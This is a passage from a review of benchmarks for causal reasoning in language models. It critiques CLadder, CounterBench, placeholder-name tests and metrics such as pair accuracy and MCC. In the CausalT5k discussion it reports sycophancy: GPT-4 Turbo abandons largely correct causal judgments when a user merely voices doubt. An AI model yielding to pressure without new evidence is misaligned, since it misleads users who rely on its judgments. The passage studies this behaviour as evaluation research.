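| Explaining away | 92.2% | 97.4% | 98.3% |
| Average treatment effect | 96.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| Back-door adjustment | 62.2% | 82.4% | 92.4% |
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| Effect of treatment on the treated | 99.0% | 81.6% | 88.6% |
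| Natural direct effect | 81.2% | 80.2% | 89.6% |
| Natural indirect effect | 81.5% | 79.0% | 93.3% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 70.1% | 94.0% |
| All questions | 86.8% | 81.4% | 94.7% |

The random forest beat GPT-5.5 without reasoning and came within eight points of it with reasoning, meaning that the model worked through intermediate steps before answering. The comparison is not quite even, because the forest trained on thousands of labeled questions from the same generator. The forest's score shows how well a system could do by learning surface patterns.

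Some of the forest's inputs are also less superficial than others. Finding a marginal probability requires multiplying and adding the numbers in the question, so a classifier that receives their products already has part of the correct calculation. But questions about marginal probabilities are about association and require no causal reasoning.

The forest's scores work out to 92% on association, 96% on intervention and 79% on counterfactuals. The 13 models that Shrestha and colleagues tested had a similar drop on counterfactuals, which they attribute to the greater complexity of such questions. Since a classifier with no concept of causation shows the same drop, the drop by itself isn't evidence that a system has mastered the lower rungs but not the highest.

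Average treatment effects are the standard textbook question about interventions, but a high score on them is especially weak evidence of causal reasoning. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from 2024, scored 52% on CLadder overall and 88% on average treatment effects. It probably didn't need to have seen CLadder to do this, since comparing the first two numbers in a question is an obvious thing to try.

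### Contamination by a question generator

Contamination usually means that a model's training data included the test questions. Newly generated questions prevent that, but a model can still learn patterns from a generator's earlier questions and apply them to new ones.

Clarke and colleagues showed that this can happen by training four open models that had probably seen little or no CLadder data. Before training, the models scored between 52% and 64%. They trained on public CLadder questions and were tested on new ones. Only the final answer counted toward the training objective, so the models didn't practice working through the steps. After 2,000 examples all four exceeded 80%, and after 16,000 all exceeded 94%, about the same as GPT-5.5 with reasoning.

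The largest of these models has about ten times as many parameters as the smallest, but the models improved at about the same rate. Clarke and colleagues consider this more consistent with learning surface features than with learning to reason. That is plausible, though similar learning curves are indirect evidence. More importantly, a model with 3 billion parameters can reach 94% without writing down any steps, so a score in the mid-nineties doesn't require explicit causal analysis.

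Commercial models have had many chances to learn the same patterns. Jin, Chen and colleagues published 41,748 example questions along with the generator, and people have copied the questions into many public repositories. Newer models have scored steadily higher on CLadder, but they are both more capable and more likely to have seen the data, so either could explain the trend. Developers of commercial models mostly do not disclose their training data, so exposure is hard to confirm or rule out.

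Shrestha and colleagues tested their 13 models for memorization by giving each one the dataset's name, web address and description, along with two example questions, and asking it to complete three others. No model could do so. Clarke and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.7% on their new questions and between 94.1% and 95.2% on the four public versions of CLadder, so it seems to gain nothing from having seen particular questions. Neither check can detect learned patterns, because these would help equally with old and new questions and wouldn't enable a model to recite any of them.

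### Deleting information the answer depends on

Researchers can also study how models answer by deleting parts of the question. A CLadder item begins with a sentence of background and a description of the causal graph. Clarke and colleagues tested five leading models with each of these deleted, and then with both deleted. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. They argue that the models can't be doing formal causal reasoning, since an effect is not identifiable without the graph.

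This conclusion goes too far. More than a third of the questions ask about association (marginal probabilities, correlations or explaining away), and answering them doesn't require the graph once the relevant probabilities are known. In many others, the remaining text hints at the graph. Without its opening, the office item would still give dismissal rates split by the CEO's decision and the share of each decision, and a statistician would probably adjust for that decision. The deletion shows that models don't need the stated graph to answer CLadder questions, but not that they ignore it when it is there.

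The researchers then deleted the first probability, the second, or all of them, so that nobody could calculate the answer. They expected accuracy to fall to 50%, but the models' accuracy stayed 11 to 21 points above that.

A good reasoner forced to answer yes or no would also stay above 50%. Collider and back-door questions don't depend on probabilities, and deterministic counterfactuals presumably don't either. These make up 15% of the questions, so answering them perfectly and guessing on the rest would give 57%. If only one number is deleted, the remaining numbers still help. For example, if the chance of dismissal with a signature is 81%, the missing chance without it is more likely to be below 81% than above. When two independent numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a reasoner who sees only one can guess which is larger with at best 75% accuracy. If all the numbers are missing,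 the reasoner may still be able to guess the answer from the story.

Ideally, the models would have responded that the questions could no longer be answered. But a model's guesses on a damaged question are weak evidence about how it answers an intact one.

Clarke and colleagues ran questions about marginal probabilities 100 times each on GPT-5.2, then removed one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and ran each altered version another 100 times. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but was almost always wrong when they removed "hard" from "hard-working". It answered a nearly identical question about other people correctly only 8% of the time, but removing any one of several unimportant tokens raised this to almost 100%.

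No method that calculates the answer would behave like this, but GPT-5.2 seems to have answered these questions without reasoning. Without it, the model gets 75% of marginal-probability questions right, against 99% with reasoning. In one such question from CLadder, a manager signs termination letters 39% of the time, and the employee's chance of dismissal is 60% with a letter and 22% without one. The model must decide whether dismissal is less likely than not overall. This requires two multiplications and an addition, 0.39 × 0.60 + 0.61 × 0.22 ≈ 0.37. A model that has to answer at once may make a rough estimate, and a small change in wording can change its answer. The experiment therefore shows that answers without reasoning are fragile, but it is weak evidence about the scores above 90%, which all came from models with reasoning.

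### Whether the models use the shortcuts

A system can clearly pass CLadder without causal reasoning. Clarke and colleagues conclude that leading models most likely do so, using patterns they learned from exposure to CLadder data, but the evidence for this second claim is mixed.

The models don't do best where the generator's patterns are strongest, though they should if they had learned those patterns. For collider questions, the wording alone determines the answer, and the random forest scores 100%. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 scores 59% on them, GPT-5.6 Sol 70% and GPT-5.5 94.5%. For the effect of treatment on the treated, the forest scores 99%, mostly by comparing two numbers, while all three models score 88% or 89%. For deterministic counterfactuals, the forest scores at chance and the models score between 89% and 94%. The models are therefore not doing what the random forest does. They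 may have learned subtler patterns, as the fine-tuned models probably did, but it would be odd for them to learn those and miss the obvious ones.

GPT-5.5 with reasoning also does about equally well on the easy and hard versions of CLadder, scoring 94.2% and 94.5%. The hard version reverses the causal directions, so a model that answered from the story alone would do well on the easy version and badly on the hard one. GPT-5.5 scores 94.1% on the version with nonsense words, which has no familiar story.

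Reasoning improves GPT-5.5's score most on questions where a shortcut would help least. It adds only 3 points on questions about average treatment effects, which require just a comparison of two numbers, with no intermediate steps. It adds 24 points each on correlations and deterministic counterfactuals, which usually require a calculation or a chain of inferences. The 38-point gain on collider questions is harder to explain by better arithmetic, since they require none. On those questions, the extra steps may help the model avoid treating the correlation it was given as a causal effect.

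Results from Shrestha and colleagues also suggest that models can calculate the answers. They had GPT-4o write a program for each question using DoWhy, a software library for causal inference, and then answer from the program's output. Its overall score rose from 82% to 91%, and its score on counterfactuals with everyday content from 70% to over 92%. The prompt included three example programs, one for each rung, so GPT-4o did not have to devise the method unaided, but it did have to write a suitable program for each new question.

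The same researchers read 100 of GPT-4o's wrong answers from the original setup. The model had misinterpreted the question in 42, used a wrong formula in 27, relied on intuition instead of calculating in 23, and copied the data incorrectly in 8. The smaller GPT-4o mini relied on intuition in 40 of 100 cases. So at least sometimes, these models attempt the intended calculation and get it wrong, and the weaker model was more likely to skip it.

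None of this shows that the ability extends beyond CLadder's templates. *RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) added a sentence to CLadder items that told the model to suppose one of the stated facts were different. This lowered accuracy by about 20%, much more than adding irrelevant information did. The new sentence makes a question harder as well as less familiar, so reliance on familiar forms may not explain the whole drop. The best models tested are also now old.

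Most likely, models with reasoning calculate many of their answers to CLadder questions, while models without it depend more on rough comparisons. But a CLadder score alone isn't enough to establish this, because a fine-tuned model can get the same score from surface patterns.

### The puzzling scores on CounterBench

If models had a general ability to reason about causes, it should carry over to other tests. Clarke and colleagues tried CounterBench, a set of counterfactual questions about variables with made-up names, which Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *CounterBench*, developed independently of the CLadder team. The results on 1,200 questions look devastating:

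| System | Score on CounterBench |
|---|---|
| Nine tests of commercial models, with and without reasoning | 48.6% to 52.2% |
| Four open models before fine-tuning | 50.4% to 50.8% |
| The same four after fine-tuning on 4,000 CLadder questions | 59.2% to 71.5% |
| Random forest | 79.1% |

Clarke and colleagues conclude that high scores on CLadder do not generalize. Before accepting this, we should check whether CounterBench's answers are right, its questions are clear, and the models had a fair chance to answer.

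Wrong labels are probably not the problem. The labels come from deterministic causal models, so the answer to each question follows by simple logic, and in a human check, the labels matched people's judgments 97.75% of the time.

The meaning of "causes" is a more serious problem. In the worked examples of Chen and colleagues, an effect is absent whenever its stated causes are absent. If a question says that rain causes floods and asks whether there would have been a flood without rain, the answer by this convention is no. In ordinary English, "rain causes floods" doesn't rule out other causes, such as a burst dam, so a careful reader might say yes or refuse to answer. When the question uses made-up words, there is no background knowledge to settle which meaning is intended. A low score might therefore mean only that a model does not follow this convention.

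Accuracy also depends on the prompt. Clarke and colleagues asked the commercial models for a one-word answer, and GPT-4o scored 52.2%. Chen and colleagues got a similar 52.8% with a plain prompt, but GPT-4o scored 89.4% when they gave it step-by-step guidance and worked examples. The examples show both the method and the convention, so we can't tell which helped more. Either way, GPT-4o can answer most of these questions.

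A reasoning model can work through a problem before giving a one-word answer, yet GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 50.3%. Two months earlier, in *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) had reported 83.6% for GPT-5.5 on CounterBench and between 77% and 86% for all six leading models they tested. They probably used only a subset of the questions, since some of their percentages don't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 1,200, but that can hardly explain a gap of more than 30 points.

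Something other than failed reasoning seems to affect the open models' scores. If four models guessed independently on 1,200 questions, their scores would typically differ from 50% by about 1.4 points, so four scores within 0.4 points of one another would be quite a coincidence. Such close scores would be unsurprising if the yes and no answers are balanced and each model gave the same answer almost every time, which could happen if the models consistently misread the questions. Reporting how often each model said yes would help settle this.

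The random forest's 79.1% is just as hard to interpret, because Clarke and colleagues do not say which questions they trained it on for this test. If they trained it on CLadder, the result is strange, since the forest was at chance on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, the type most similar to CounterBench. If they trained it on CounterBench, the forest transferred nothing between the tests, and its score means that CounterBench has surface patterns of its own.

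The fine-tuned models' results are evidence against the audit's main hypothesis. Training on CLadder raised their CounterBench scores by between 9 and 21 points. If the commercial models had learned CLadder's patterns in the same way, at least some should have shown a similar gain, but none did. Clarke and colleagues themselves note that commercial models don't seem to rely on the features that transferred for the forest and the fine-tuned models. Until someone explains why GPT-5.5 gets 50% in one study and 84% in another, the CounterBench results are not good evidence that its performance on CLadder fails to generalize.

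### Secret generators and trained baselines

Clarke and colleagues doubt that fixing CLadder's patterns one by one would be enough, because many are hard to spot and seem to result from using a program to generate the questions. One of the three approaches they suggest is a generator realistic enough that any pattern in its questions also holds in the real world. They think this is unlikely to work unless the data come from real systems.

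A more practical option is to keep the generator and all its questions secret, as the organizers of some causal inference competitions have done. Models then can't learn its patterns in advance. But secrecy is hard to maintain when testing commercial models, since the tester has to send the questions to the companies' servers. Secrecy also doesn't prevent shortcuts that models find without having seen the generator's questions before, such as comparing the first two numbers.

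If neither is feasible, they recommend always comparing a language model with a simpler model trained on the public data. The comparison is most informative when made separately for each question type. The random forest scores below 90% on four of CLadder's ten types: back-door adjustment, natural direct effects, natural indirect effects, and deterministic counterfactuals. On those four together, GPT-5.5 with reasoning leads the forest by 20 points (92% to 72%), compared with 8 points on the whole test.

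The size of the lead also depends on how strong the baseline is. GPT-5.5 has almost no overall lead over the small language models that Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned on 16,000 questions. A tester who compares a model only with the random forest may therefore give it too much credit. Comparing it only with the fine-tuned models may give it too little, because matching their score doesn't show that the model used their method.

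## Paired questions that change the wording or reverse the causal structure

Small models can match GPT-5.5's score on CLadder after training on the benchmark's question patterns, so testers need a way to tell reliance on these patterns apart from causal reasoning. One way is to ask two versions of a question. If only the wording differs, the system's answer should stay the same, a requirement called invariance. If the causal structure differs in a way that changes the right answer, the system's answer should change too, which is called sensitivity.

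The patient example can supply a pair of each kind. Giving the drug a made-up name changes only the wording, so the right answer is still a gain of 10 points. To reverse the causal structure, we can keep every number in the patient table but change the story, so that a coin flip decides who gets the treatment and Z is a complication that 80% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones develop. The treatment X now affects Z instead of Z affecting X, and nothing confounds the comparison. The raw recovery rates, 58% with treatment and 72% without, now give the right answer, which is that the treatment lowers recovery by 14 points. A system that always adjusts for Z would answer that the treatment helps in both stories, which is right only in the original. One that always compares the raw rates would answer that it harms in both, which is right only in the changed version.

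### Pair accuracy

Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which a system answers both questions correctly. Suppose the right answer is yes to one question in each pair and no to the other. A system that always answers yes gets 50% of the questions right but 0% of the pairs. A system that flips a coin for each question averages 50% of the questions and 25% of the pairs. If a system gets a fraction *a* of the questions right, and *a* is at least one half, its pair accuracy is between 2*a* − 1 and *a*. For example, a system with 75% of the questions right has a pair accuracy of 50% if each mistake falls in a different pair, and 75% if the mistakes fall two to a pair.

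A system that always says yes gives perfectly consistent answers to pairs that differ only in wording, and it gets both questions right whenever the correct answer is yes. Perfect consistency therefore does not show that a system is reasoning, so a good test also needs pairs that reverse the causal structure.

Testers often report only the average accuracy on each version. But a system that scores 60% on both the original and the reworded questions may have got the same questions right both times or largely different ones.

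### Replacing names with placeholders

In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) measured how much accuracy models lose when questions no longer contain familiar names. In a CLadder question about smoking and cancer, for example, the two variables become X1 and X2, while the numbers and the right answer stay the same. The Caliper gap is accuracy on the original questions minus accuracy on the altered ones.

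They also used two sets of everyday questions. CRASS has 274 four-option questions about what would have happened if something in a situation had been different. e-CARE has two-option questions about causes and effects, and they used 1,000 of these. Neither set comes with a list of variables, so the program replaced every noun. The table gives average accuracy before and after the replacement.

| Questions | Guessing | Five models, 3.8 to 14 billion parameters | Loss | Nine models, 70 billion or more | Loss |
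|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, association | 50% | 50.8% → 51.2% | −0.4 | n/a | n/a |
| CLadder, intervention | 50% | 61.8% → 54.2% | 7.6 | 64.2% → 57.5% | 6.7 |
| CLadder, counterfactual | 50% | 56.0% → 53.4% | 2.7 | n/a | n/a |
| CRASS | 25% | 74.8% → 47.8% | 27.0 | 91.6% → 62.0% | 29.6 |
| e-CARE | 50% | 68.3% → 57.2% | 11.1 | 81.1% → 63.0% | 18.0 |

The averages for the smaller models on CRASS and e-CARE leave out one model that gave the same answer to every question.

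Thirteen of the 14 models lost accuracy on the intervention questions. The smaller models lost the most on stories where most people already have a view about what causes what. They lost 21 points on a story about vaccines and 12 on one about smoking, but gained 9 on one about water. Each figure is noisy because the 500 questions are spread over dozens of stories, but the pattern suggests that these models answer partly from prior beliefs about the subject.

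Yu and Zhou go further and conclude that the models show little evidence of causal reasoning once the names are gone. To rule out the possibility that placeholders make any question harder to read, they point out that the models lost no accuracy on the association questions or on CLadder's questions that already use nonsense words, where the average gap was about zero. But the smaller models were near chance on both kinds of question before the names were replaced. On the nonsense-word questions about interventions, one model answered no every time and another answered yes 92% of the time. A model that is already guessing has no accuracy to lose, so these results can't show that placeholders are harmless.

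The printed examples suggest that the placeholders make some questions confusing or wrong. In one, the program replaces "drinking" with X2 but leaves "drink" unchanged, so the data are still about people who drink coffee while the question is whether "X2 coffee" makes something more likely. In another, the outcome is X3 in the data but X2 in the question, so unless this is a misprint, the altered question is about the wrong variable. Yu and Zhou acknowledge that some altered questions are ungrammatical, but they don't think this explains the main result.

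Yu and Zhou also gave the models no chance to reason before answering, because they took each CLadder answer from the probabilities the model gave to yes and no as its first word. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, lost only 3.2 points on CLadder's intervention questions, though about a fifth of its outputs contained no readable answer. The CLadder audit found that GPT-5.5 with reasoning does about equally well with or without nonsense words. Even without reasoning, Qwen2.5-14B, one of the smaller models, scored 72% on the placeholder questions after seeing five solved examples, compared with 64% on the original questions without examples. The 7.6-point loss is therefore reasonable evidence that models rely on familiar names when they have to answer immediately, but it doesn't show how well they do when they can reason first.

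The much larger losses on CRASS and e-CARE are even weaker evidence. If a question is about whether a cup that fell on a rug would have broken on concrete, replacing every noun leaves an X1 that fell on an X2 and might have fallen on an X3. Nobody could tell whether it would have broken, so even a perfect reasoner would lose accuracy. On e-CARE, the share of correct answers that became wrong rose from 21% when the program replaced two nouns or fewer to 37% when it replaced eight or more, as we would expect if the deleted nouns contained information needed for the answer.

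### Rewordings, distractions and missing facts

Unfamiliar names raised accuracy instead of lowering it in a test that left the rest of the question unchanged. *CausalityCheck* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026) starts with questions about news events, each with a passage of context. Language models wrote three more versions of each question, and people checked them. One version rewords the question, another adds an irrelevant detail, and the third replaces one important name throughout with an invented word. Averaged over 18 models and four kinds of task, accuracy was 64% on the original wording, 61% on the reworded version, 63% with the irrelevant detail and 68% with the invented name.

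The invented name helped 17 of the 18 models. Li and colleagues attribute this to models answering from memory when the name is real and relying on the passage when it is unknown. This is plausible and doesn't contradict the CRASS results, because here the passage still contains the facts needed. But an invented word also stands out, and if it appears more often in right answers than in wrong ones, models could use it to identify the right ones. Screening also removed different numbers of questions from each version, so differences of a few points may partly reflect which questions remained.

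Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 answered the underlying questions correctly more than 99% of the time. When they had to judge whether a stated causal chain behind an answer was correct, they scored 59% and 56%, where guessing would give 50%. Li and colleagues conclude that models often reach the right answer through a wrong causal chain. They also suspect that the models remember the news stories, so the near-perfect scores on the underlying questions are poor evidence of causal reasoning. The low scores on chains are harder to interpret because a language model made the wrong chains by altering correct ones, and some alterations may be hard to recognize as errors. Grok 4 scored 77%, however, so they can't all be hard to recognize.

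A model can easily get a yes-or-no question right by luck, however it is worded. In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) instead required the size of the effect to four decimal places. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on seven kinds of causal calculation, then tested it on the original questions from the CaLM benchmark and on five altered sets that they call CauGym. Some copies of the model learned by imitating written solutions, and others by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The table compares them with the much larger DeepSeek-R1, which did not receive this causal training.

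| Test set | Reinforcement learning (mean of two methods) | Imitation | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 93% | 70% | 57% |
| Reworded | 86% | 62% | 65% |
| Name of the task removed | 90% | 40% | 38% |
| Only questions that require adjustment | 84% | 54% | 41% |
| Two useless facts added | 90% | 66% | n/a |
| Two necessary facts removed | 82% | 54% | n/a |

The original questions name the quantity to calculate, such as the average treatment effect. Without that name, the imitation-trained model lost 30 points, so it had apparently been using the name to pick a formula. The models trained by reinforcement learning lost only about 3 points and also did well on the questions that require adjustment. Exact answers to those questions are much better evidence that a model worked out the effect of an intervention than correct yes-or-no answers, because a rough comparison of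 two probabilities isn't enough to produce them.

The comparison with DeepSeek-R1 is not entirely fair, because the answer key appears to be wrong in the worked example for one of the seven tasks, the effect of treatment on the treated. The example describes an invented world in which traffic congestion affects "appearance". Appearance is high 44% of the time when congestion is low and 5% when congestion is high. The question is whether, in cases with low congestion, appearance would have been more likely to be high if congestion had been high. The natural answer is no, but the key has yes because it subtracts the two probabilities in the opposite order. If the key does this throughout, trained models learn the convention, while untrained models lose marks for correct answers. The scores fit this explanation, since OpenAI's o3 got 84% on average treatment effects but 30% on this task, whereas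 the best trained model got 90%.

Removing necessary facts tests sensitivity, because the right response changes from a number to a statement that the question can't be answered. Chen and colleagues told the models what to write if information was missing, but only for this set. Since every question in the set seems to lack information, a system that always gave that response would score 100%. A fair test would mix these questions with complete ones under the same instructions, or count only pairs in which the system both answers the complete question and declines the incomplete one.

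### Similar questions with opposite answers

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) puts models that rely on wording at a disadvantage, because the form of a question doesn't give away its answer. The two questions in each pair are about the same three events. One pair asks whether an increase in umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during monsoon season, and whether monsoon season will cause an increase in both umbrella sales and traffic jams. The answers are no and yes. Another pair has the same form but is about typing practice, typing speed and the week of a city's budget. Its first answer is yes, because practice improves speed, and its second is no.

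The researchers put one question from each pair in the training data and the other in the test. A system that learned to associate a set of events with the answer it had seen would get every test question wrong. They trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, in three ways and tested it on 1,000 questions for each of three causal structures:

| Training | Confounder | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
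| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Written reasoning and answers | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Written reasoning, gradually dropped | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

Wang and colleagues interpret the poor results of training on answers alone as a sign that the model relied on similarity of meaning instead of causal structure. But relying purely on similarity should have pushed accuracy toward zero, and accuracy barely changed, so the model seems to have learned little about using either one.

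Training on written reasoning clearly helped, but the reason is uncertain. The reasoning describes the causal structure, for example by stating that no causal path leads from one event to the other. Both questions in a pair are about the same events, so this text also contains information about the test question. The model still had to apply that information to a different question with the opposite answer, which requires more than matching words, but it may not have had to work out the causal structure itself.

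In another experiment, the researchers inserted irrelevant sentences before the reasoning in the training data. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 points with ordinary written reasoning and 9 points when they gradually dropped the reasoning from the training objective. They see this as evidence that the second method relies less on surface meaning. However, that method drops text from the beginning onward, so it should cope better with irrelevant sentences placed there, whether or not it improves causal reasoning.

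*CausalFlip* doesn't fully test sensitivity to causal structure. Each pair contains two different questions about the same structure, whereas the two versions of the patient story use the same question with different structures. The questions also contain no data, so they test knowledge about monsoons and typing more than reasoning from given facts. Pair accuracy isn't available because one question from each pair is in the training data.

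### Errors of acceptance and rejection

Many causal tests present a claim and ask the system whether it is justified. The system's acceptance accuracy is the share of valid claims it accepts, and its rejection accuracy is the share of invalid claims it rejects. Statisticians call these sensitivity and specificity, but sensitivity here does not mean responding to a change in causal structure.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines the two kinds of mistake in one number. Let TP be the number of valid claims accepted, TN the number of invalid claims rejected, FP the number of invalid claims accepted and FN the number of valid claims rejected. Then

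MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √( (TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TP + FP)(TN + FN) ).

It is 1 if every answer is right, about 0 if the system guesses, and −1 if every answer is wrong. The table shows four systems judging 50 valid and 50 invalid claims. The last column gives the possible pair accuracy if each valid claim had an invalid counterpart.

| System | Valid claims accepted | Invalid claims rejected | Accuracy | MCC | Pairs fully right |
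|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts | 50 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| Skeptical | 20 | 48 | 68% | 0.43 | 36% to 40% |
| Credulous | 48 | 20 | 68% | 0.43 | 36% to 40% |
| Even-handed | 34 | 34 | 68% | 0.36 | 36% to 68% |

(For the first system, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0.)

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is most useful when one kind of claim is more common. If 90 of 100 claims were valid, a system that accepted everything would have an accuracy of 90% but an MCC of 0. However, the skeptical and credulous systems have the same MCC even though they would give very different advice, so testers should also report the two underlying rates. Chang and Geng note in *RAudit* (2026) that CLadder doesn't report them.

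The skeptical row shows real figures for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, taken from *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026). This test has 5,147 cases. Some have valid evidence, such as a randomized trial or a lottery, and others have a flaw, such as confounding or reverse causation. On a balanced set of 100 cases, Haiku rejected almost every flawed claim but also 60% of the valid ones. GPT-4 Turbo made no mistakes, and GPT-5.2 accepted 90% of the valid claims and rejected all the flawed ones.

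The samples are small. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) reports the same results and gives a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 55% for Haiku's 40%. However, Chang's table lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model that accepted 60% of the valid claims, while Geng and colleagues list the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Another experiment in *CausalT5k* shows why the balance of claims matters. Geng and colleagues gave six models 1,360 cases in which a correlation suggests a causal claim that is wrong. Accuracy ranged from 82.7% for GPT-3.5 to 98.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers treat the errors as cases where a model used evidence of association to answer a question about an intervention. But since every claim was wrong, a system that rejected all causal claims would have scored 100%, so the results don't show whether a model understands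 interventions or distrusts causal claims in general.

*CausalT5k* also includes an unusual test of invariance, in which the user doubts a model's judgment of a claim and asks it to think again, without giving new evidence. Over 304 cases, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 61.5%, while GPT-5.2's fell only from 87.8% to 84.5%. GPT-4 Turbo was better at the initial causal judgments but much worse at sticking to them. Its score after the challenge, taken alone, might wrongly suggest that it couldn't make these judgments.

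*CLEAR-3K* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2026) examines how the two kinds of error change with model size. Its 3,008 questions come from school materials for grades 9 to 12. Each has an assertion and a reason, and the model decides whether the reason explains the assertion. In the hardest questions, both statements are true. For example, one part of the brain coordinates movement and another controls coughing, but the second fact doesn't explain the first. The researchers tested 21 open models from five families. The table gives results for the smallest and largest model in each family when both statements were true.

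| Model | Explanations accepted | Non-explanations rejected | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 12% | 87% | −0.01 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 85% | 64% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 27% | 73% | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 87% | 66% | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 79% | 65% | 0.44 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 85% | 69% | 0.55 |
| Phi-4, 4 billion | 78% | 65% | 0.43 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 78% | 78% | 0.55 |
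| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 90% | 36% | 0.32 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 93% | 36% | 0.37 |

Liu and colleagues report that models shift from too much skepticism to too much acceptance as they get larger. The shift is clear in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 but not in the other three families, whose smallest models already accepted most explanations. "Skepticism" also implies more discernment than the smallest Llama 3 model showed. With 1 billion parameters, it accepted 12% of the real explanations and 13% of the false ones, so it rejected most explanations whether or not they were real.

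No model had an MCC above 0.55, including OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which was given a smaller test of 400 questions. Incorrect labels are probably not the main cause of the low scores, since two experienced teachers agreed with 96% of the labels in a sample of 300. Newer models may do better, since GPT-5-mini is the most capable commercial model in the study.

The researchers looked for the source of the errors by measuring how similar in meaning the two statements were. Among pairs with no explanatory link, those that the larger Phi-4 wrongly accepted had an average similarity of 0.571, against 0.547 for those it correctly rejected. They conclude that models mistake similarity for causation. The difference is consistent across the models they examined, but it is only about a third of the typical spread within each group. Statements that are linked by a real explanation are also more similar,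 averaging about 0.586, so similarity is some evidence of an explanatory link even though it can mislead.

Not all the explanations are causal, either. A quarter of the questions are about mathematics, and in one of them an angle is 110° because it forms a straight line with a 70° angle. This explanation is correct, but it doesn't describe a cause. A high MCC on *CLEAR-3K* would show that a model can recognize explanations in schoolwork, which is different from predicting the effect of an intervention.

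## Consistency among a system's own causal answers

Most of the tests so far need an answer key, which is hard to get for real causal questions. A tester can instead check whether a system's answers are consistent with each other. Some combinations of answers cannot all come from one causal model. A tester who finds such a combination knows that at least one answer is wrong, even without knowing which.

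Suppose a system reads the patient records and answers that treatment raises recovery by 10 points in severe cases, raises it by 10 points in mild cases, and lowers it by 14 points across all patients. Every patient is either a severe or a mild case, so the average effect must also be 10 points, and no causal model of these patients can give all three answers. The system probably compared treated and untreated patients of the same severity for the first two answers but used raw recovery rates for the third. This check compares answers to different questions, unlike a rewording check, which compares answers to the same question worded differently.

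### Necessity and sufficiency

Several consistency tests use two counterfactual quantities. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the effect would not have occurred without the cause, in cases where both occurred. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that the cause would have produced the effect, in cases where neither occurred. Write x and y for the presence of the cause and the effect, x′ and y′ for their absence, and Y_x for the value Y would take if someone set X to x. Then

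PN = P(Y_x′ = y′ | X = x, Y = y)

PS = P(Y_x = y | X = x′, Y = y′)

The one chance in six that treatment would have worked for the severe, untreated patient is a probability of sufficiency.

*Does Reasoning Emerge?* (González and Nori, 2024) uses an arithmetic example in which the cause is divisibility by 3 and the effect is divisibility by 6. Of the whole numbers from 1 to 400, 133 are divisible by 3, and 66 of those are also even and therefore divisible by 6. None of the 66 would be divisible by 6 if it were not divisible by 3, so the probability of necessity (PN) is 1. The other 267 numbers are divisible by neither 3 nor 6. Of these, 134 are even and would be divisible by 6 if they were divisible by 3, so the probability of sufficiency (PS) is 134/267, or about 0.50.

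If the cause never prevents the effect, a condition called monotonicity, both quantities follow from simpler probabilities:

PN = (P(y) − P(y | do(x′))) / P(x, y)

PS = (P(y | do(x)) − P(y)) / P(x′, y′)

González and Nori use these formulas to test language models. For each number, they ask whether it is divisible by 6 (the factual question) and whether it would be if its divisibility by 3 were different (the counterfactual question). They then put the shares of yes answers into the formulas and compare the resulting PN and PS with the true values. GPT-4's answers gave a PN of 0.984 and a PS of 0.505, both nearly right. GPT-3.5 answered the factual questions almost perfectly but got more than a quarter of the counterfactual ones wrong. Some of those errors may be due to the strangeness of the counterfactual question, since a number such as 10 could not have been divisible by 3.

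The implied PN is very sensitive to mistakes. When González and Nori randomly changed 5% of the correct counterfactual answers, the implied PN fell to between 0.5 and 0.9. Each answer that wrongly states that a number would be divisible by 6 without being divisible by 3 lowers PN by 1/66, so 20 such mistakes among the 400 answers reduce it to about 0.70, and 80 reduce it to −0.21. A probability can't be negative, so a tester who knows only that the cause never prevents the effect can tell that the answers contradict each other.

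That condition fails in another of their three problems, whether the sum of three whole numbers is even. If the first number and the sum are both even, making the first number odd always makes the sum odd, so by definition PN is 1. But half of the sums are even whether the first number is even or odd, so the formula gives 0. GPT-2, a much weaker model, got an accurate PN on this problem. If González and Nori also took the true value from the formula, GPT-2 could have got it by guessing, because random answers also give a PN near 0. Across the three problems, only GPT-4's estimates on divisibility matched both the true PN and the true PS.

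### Inconsistency rates

PN and PS are averages, so mistakes about different cases can cancel out. *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (Hüyük, Xu and colleagues, 2024) therefore checks each case separately. For necessity, a case falls into one of three categories: the cause was necessary, it was not, or the question does not arise because the cause or the effect was absent. The necessity inconsistency rate (N-IR) is the share of cases that a system's answers put in the wrong category. The sufficiency inconsistency rate (S-IR) does the same for sufficiency. Two more rates cover cases where only the cause or only the effect occurred, and the overall score averages all four.

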